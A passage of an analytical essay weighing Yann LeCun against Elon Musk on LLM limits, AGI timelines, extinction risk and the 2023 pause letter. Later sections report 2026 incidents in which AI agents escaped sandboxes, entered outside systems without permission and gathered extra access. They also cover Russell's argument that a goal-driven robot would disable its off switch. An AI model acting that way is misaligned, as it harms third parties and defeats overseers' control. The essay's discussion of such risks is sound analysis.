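LeCun wants language systems to plan in a similar way. They would score whole answers, search for the best one in an abstract space, and only then turn it into words. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) argues that such designs postpone computation that LLMs do in small steps. To get a probability, an LLM compares the options for one token at a time, whereas a model that scores whole answers has to take every possible answer into account. LeCun can reply that he only needs to find the best answer, not its probability, but finding it may be just as hard. He himself says in *Learning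 Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that such searches are intractable most of the time.

LeCun now has a financial interest in this view through AMI Labs. He told CNBC that there would be no "generalized reliable agentic systems" without world models, in remarks that The Next Web described as a pitch for his own alternative. But he published his proposal in 2022, when he worked for a company that was developing LLMs, so his financial interest doesn't explain why he first came to this view, though it might make him slower to give it up.

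### Do today's systems still count as LLMs?

The strongest objection to LeCun is that systems built on LLMs now do much of what he said they couldn't. They prove famous theorems, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They probably couldn't do either without some ability to reason and plan.

In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that a system that generates many candidate answers and uses a separate network to choose among them is "no longer" a pure LLM. He says this is a primitive form of the search he recommends. He also points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can learn from its own attempts in programming and mathematics. On this view, the Riemann proof shows what an LLM can do with a proof checker, and LeCun never denied that search works.

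LeCun may be right that a bare next-token predictor will not reach human-level intelligence, but hardly anyone is trying to get there with one. If an LLM with anything added to it no longer counts as an LLM, his claim cannot be refuted and is little help in predicting what the leading companies will achieve.

His more specific predictions are easier to judge and have held up less well. He told Fridman that LLMs reason only in a primitive way because they use the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. He acknowledged that the total also depends on the length of the answer, and reasoning models use more computation on harder problems by writing out more steps. LeCun expected systems that could plan their answers to arrive within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs. Such systems did arrive, but they still generate one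 token after another. He also thought the use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, "should be minimized" because it needs so many attempts, but it became one of the main ways to teach LLMs to reason.

LeCun called for an architecture that searches in an abstract space, using a world model learned mostly from observation. Reasoning training, tools and proof checkers are important additions to language models, but they aren't that architecture.

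By October 2026 he had narrowed the claim somewhat. At an event in Seoul, he said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These are big exceptions, but they are also the fields where results are easiest to check, which fits his explanation.

In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun extends the problem from robots to any continuous, noisy data, and he expects world models to help design materials, treat patients and control industrial processes. This version of his case is better than the one about dishwashers because it implies that LLMs will struggle with a large part of science.

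An LLM-based system would probably refute LeCun if it learned an unfamiliar physical job from a few hours of practice, without the kind of world model he proposes. So would a system that matched the best human experts for months at a time in work that computers cannot check. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence of progress toward the second result, because the index uses freelance projects and people have to judge most of them. But if LLMs stall in such work while JEPA systems overtake them, LeCun will have been right about what matters most to him.

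### His own dates, and the exchange of November 2026

LeCun has been more careful than Musk about dates. In April 2023 he expected AI to match people in all domains "in the next few decades". In March 2024 he told Fridman that getting all the necessary parts to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means 2034 at the earliest. He was vaguer in two 2026 statements. In *Learning Abstractions* he says only that human-level AI will happen at some point, after a few conceptual breakthroughs. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he says that it will not arrive "for quite a while" and that AI is "still not very good at reasoning", a claim that looked much weaker after the Riemann proof.

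Musk drew the opposite conclusion from the proof. On 22 November 2026, two days after its release, he wrote to the science communicator Liv Boeree, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can control the pace. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, LeCun's former employer, also took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving.

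Andhrajyothy gives the fullest account of LeCun's answer. LeCun said he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 cars, and that this superintelligence cannot do what a 17-year-old learns with 20 hours of practice. He said robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training, and that it was better not to mention the intelligence of cats. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that he called it "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence).

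The joke worked especially well against Musk because he had once been confident that Tesla would reach Level 5 in 2021. Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, is Level 4, which means it drives itself only within set areas and conditions. Musk had recently said that Tesla's cars didn't need Level 5.

LeCun was right that Musk had exaggerated. Superintelligence should outperform the best humans in nearly every field, and one spectacular proof doesn't show that. But self-driving cars are a poor measure of LLMs' progress, as the record of Waymo, Google's sister company, shows.

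Waymo's driverless cars are also Level 4. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Within their service areas, they already seem to drive more safely than people, though Waymo needed vastly more than 20 hours of practice to achieve this.

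The failures of driverless cars support LeCun's case better than their lack of a Level 5 label does. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most teenagers would know not to do that, even if they had never seen such a closure. LeCun thinks a world model would provide this sort of common sense.

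It is less clear what a Level 5 car would prove about LLMs. Engineers might pass LeCun's test with vast amounts of driving data and special-purpose software, without coming any closer to general intelligence. General intelligence could also arrive before such a car. In August 2026 Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that affordable Level 5 driving would need AGI first, then AI fast enough to respond in real time, and then cheap, efficient chips for the car. He thought this would take at least another five to ten years, according to Sina's *老马说｜OpenAI称L5自动驾驶仍需十年，马斯克嘲讽* (2026). If he is right, AI could match people at nearly all intellectual work for years before it passed LeCun's test.

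## Whether AI could kill everyone and should have been paused

LeCun knew that Musk had feared AI long before he had an AI company to promote. Musk worried that machines smarter than people could turn against them. The New York Times (2018) reported on a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg at which Musk refused to be talked out of his fears. According to LeCun, who was there, Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

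### Musk's estimate and the pause letter

In a debate at the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity". He said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, that the chance was 10% or 20%. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, he thought the benefits outweighed the dangers and did not explain his estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* that he repeated the range in Riyadh that October, this time as the chance that AI "goes bad". That could include outcomes short of extinction.

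Musk's figure is a guess, but his case doesn't depend on its being accurate. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. To dismiss the worry, LeCun has to show that the risk is tiny, not just that Musk overestimated it. Even if the risk is large, Musk still has to show that a pause would reduce it enough to be worth the delay.

The Future of Life Institute tried to make that case in the pause letter it published in March 2023. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody also added LeCun's name, but the organisers removed it.

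The signatories wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent audits, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". LeCun's joke about a six-month vacation left out this work. The signatories argued that a pause was needed because the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

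Six months was unlikely to be enough to meet that standard. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Andrew Ng told LeCun that a pause would make little difference if AGI was 50 years away. Six months is 1% of 50 years, but about 17% of the three years that Musk estimated later that year, so the value of a pause depends heavily on whose estimate is right.

Enforcement was a bigger problem. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, calling the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem". Hinton shared Musk's fear of extinction but still thought a pause would fail, because the research would happen in China instead.

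### Can Musk want a pause and build AI too?

LeCun's parody combined four of Musk's positions: that AI will soon surpass humans, that it may kill them, that its development should be paused, and that people should help him build it.

Musk's forecast and his warning are compatible. A machine that can outthink everyone could do more harm than one that can't, and if it is coming soon, there is less time to make it safe. So his forecast, if true, makes his warning more urgent. The warning also gives him a reason to want a pause, but wanting a pause is hard to reconcile with building AI himself.

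The dates look bad for Musk. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), he incorporated X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023. The pause letter appeared weeks later. In June he told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a contradiction, because someone can support a pause for every lab and still refuse to pause alone. The letter also covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI, then a few weeks old, had none. Grok still wasn't among the leading models in May 2024, so xAI probably did nothing during the proposed six-month pause that the letter would have forbidden.

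But this also made the letter convenient for Musk, because a pause would have reduced OpenAI's lead and given xAI time to catch up. His earlier warnings are good evidence that he meant what he signed, though he may also have been aware of the advantage.

Musk's defenders can say that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. In a 2026 passage quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic similarly argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. This is a better argument for staying in a race than for joining one. OpenAI and Google would have competed without Musk, but xAI gave them another rival with billions of dollars to spend and added a party to any future agreement to slow down. Nobody can say with much confidence how much xAI sped the others up.

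Musk's other defence is that his AI would be safer. He told the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. That doesn't follow, since scientists want to understand mice but don't always treat them well. Musk's emphasis on honesty is a better argument, because people can supervise an AI more easily if it tells them truthfully what it is doing, but someone would still have to build it to be honest. In July 2025, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, concluded that Musk had put speed before safety.

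At the launch of Grok 4 the next day, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He had said much the same in Paris in 2023. His wish to see it happen is a candid explanation of why he might want to build AI despite the danger, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the risk.

### LeCun's reasons for not worrying

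LeCun's main argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate others. LeCun says people want to dominate because they belong to a social species, while orangutans are clever but not social and do not try to dominate one another. He thinks engineers can give machines objectives that make them submissive.

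Russell replied that a machine doesn't need such an instinct to be dangerous. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange on Facebook. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these steps help achieve almost any goal.

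Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person nearby will switch it off first with probability p, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p on average, and pressing the button is worth 1. So the robot will press the button however small p is, even though it hates no one and has no instinct to survive.

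LeCun answered that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out safeguards. In Russell's example, a safeguard is easy to add. If the robot loses c points for harming the person, it will leave the person alone whenever c is greater than p.

However, that penalty would not stop the robot from making its off switch unreachable. Zador suggested a force field around the switch as an alternative to killing people, and Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too. The designers would need separate penalties for that and for any other trick they had failed to imagine.

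LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is true of errands but not of open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. A second AI might help, but people would have to be able to trust it.

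LeCun's most important answer was that people could change a machine's objective when it misbehaved. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the side effects. Russell thought this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called this unremarkable, because societies have always had to correct their incentives as they go.

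The two men disagree about whether people will be able to correct a bad objective in time. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, but doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave less time to react. A machine that pursues a fixed goal also has a reason to resist having that goal changed, as well as being switched off. Bengio suspected that LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not.

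LeCun expected AI to be easier to control than people, because engineers can directly edit its objective. That is plausible for the architecture he favours, which has a separate cost function, but much less so for LLMs, whose developers shape behaviour through training and then test the result. If LLM-based systems become dangerous first, LeCun's preferred design won't protect people from them.

He also considered much of the safety debate premature. He asked Ng, roughly, how you can design safe jet engines if you haven't invented the airplane yet, and he asked the same about seatbelts and cars. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for a machine nobody can describe, but it also undercuts his confidence that such a machine will be easy to control. In 2019 he told Russell that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could find new strategies to pursue an objective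 in the real world. By 2026 the leading laboratories had such machines, and some had already caused trouble.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

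Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about these incidents. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable.

He was right about the sandboxes. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. His claim about the agents is only partly true. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target and had not told them which systems were off limits. But in its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers intended. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and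 they were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When researchers replayed parts of its test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, which suggests that directly editing an AI's objective is harder than LeCun expected.

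Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. This reassuring finding supports LeCun's view that AI has no natural urge to dominate. It also fits Russell's argument, because his coffee robot has no other goals either and causes harm through the way it pursues its assigned goal.

The OpenAI incident gives Russell stronger support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's agents as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, and some stopped their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. This looks like a small example of gaining resources as a step towards other goals.

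None of this comes close to killing everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could recover even from that. The incidents make accidental harm by capable agents more believable, but they can't show whether the chance of extinction is 20%, 1% or much less.

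### LeCun's test for stopping

In April 2023, an audience member asked LeCun and Ng what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun distinguished real harm from imagined harm. If a small trial of a product did real harm, he said, "you should stop that product from being deployed", but not ban all AI research. Cars and aeroplanes became safer through this kind of correction.

The agents did real harm by entering other organisations' systems without permission, so LeCun's rule supports holding back the models responsible until their developers fix the problem. OpenAI did something close to this when it quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity and delayed some of its most advanced training.

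The rule is harder to apply to Claude. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5, so Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem. But Anthropic had run the original tests without the safeguards that protect its released models, and it found that one of those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. If so, LeCun's rule would require Anthropic to stop running such tests until it could contain them, but probably not to withdraw Claude from sale.

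The incidents are harder to reconcile with his view that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. The main OpenAI model was for internal research and the company never intended to release it, so a regulator with power only over products could not have stopped the tests.

Ng had made one exception to this principle, for research on dangerous viruses, because a virus can escape from a laboratory. He saw no realistic risk that AI would escape. He was thinking of an AGI able to outwit billions of people, which is far beyond what happened in 2026. But his reason for containing virus research now applies to some AI research too. That is an argument for strict rules on dangerous experiments, which would be much less restrictive than a general pause.

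### Where the two men stand now

Musk still favours slowing down, at least in words. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right" (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). His post did not commit xAI to anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed, and said he would commit to outside oversight similar to what Amodei had offered.

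LeCun has become more scathing. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and called Amodei "deluded". In June, he had likened American limits on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun rejected calls to slow AI development and called an AI takeover science fiction. According to 박, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The comparison fits poorly with his wish to leave research unregulated, since aviation regulators also control test flights.

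LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. This is a better reason for calm than his remarks about sandboxes, because gradual progress gives people a chance to learn from smaller accidents. But they need enough time between accidents to fix the problems, and Amodei wants a slowdown largely to provide that time.
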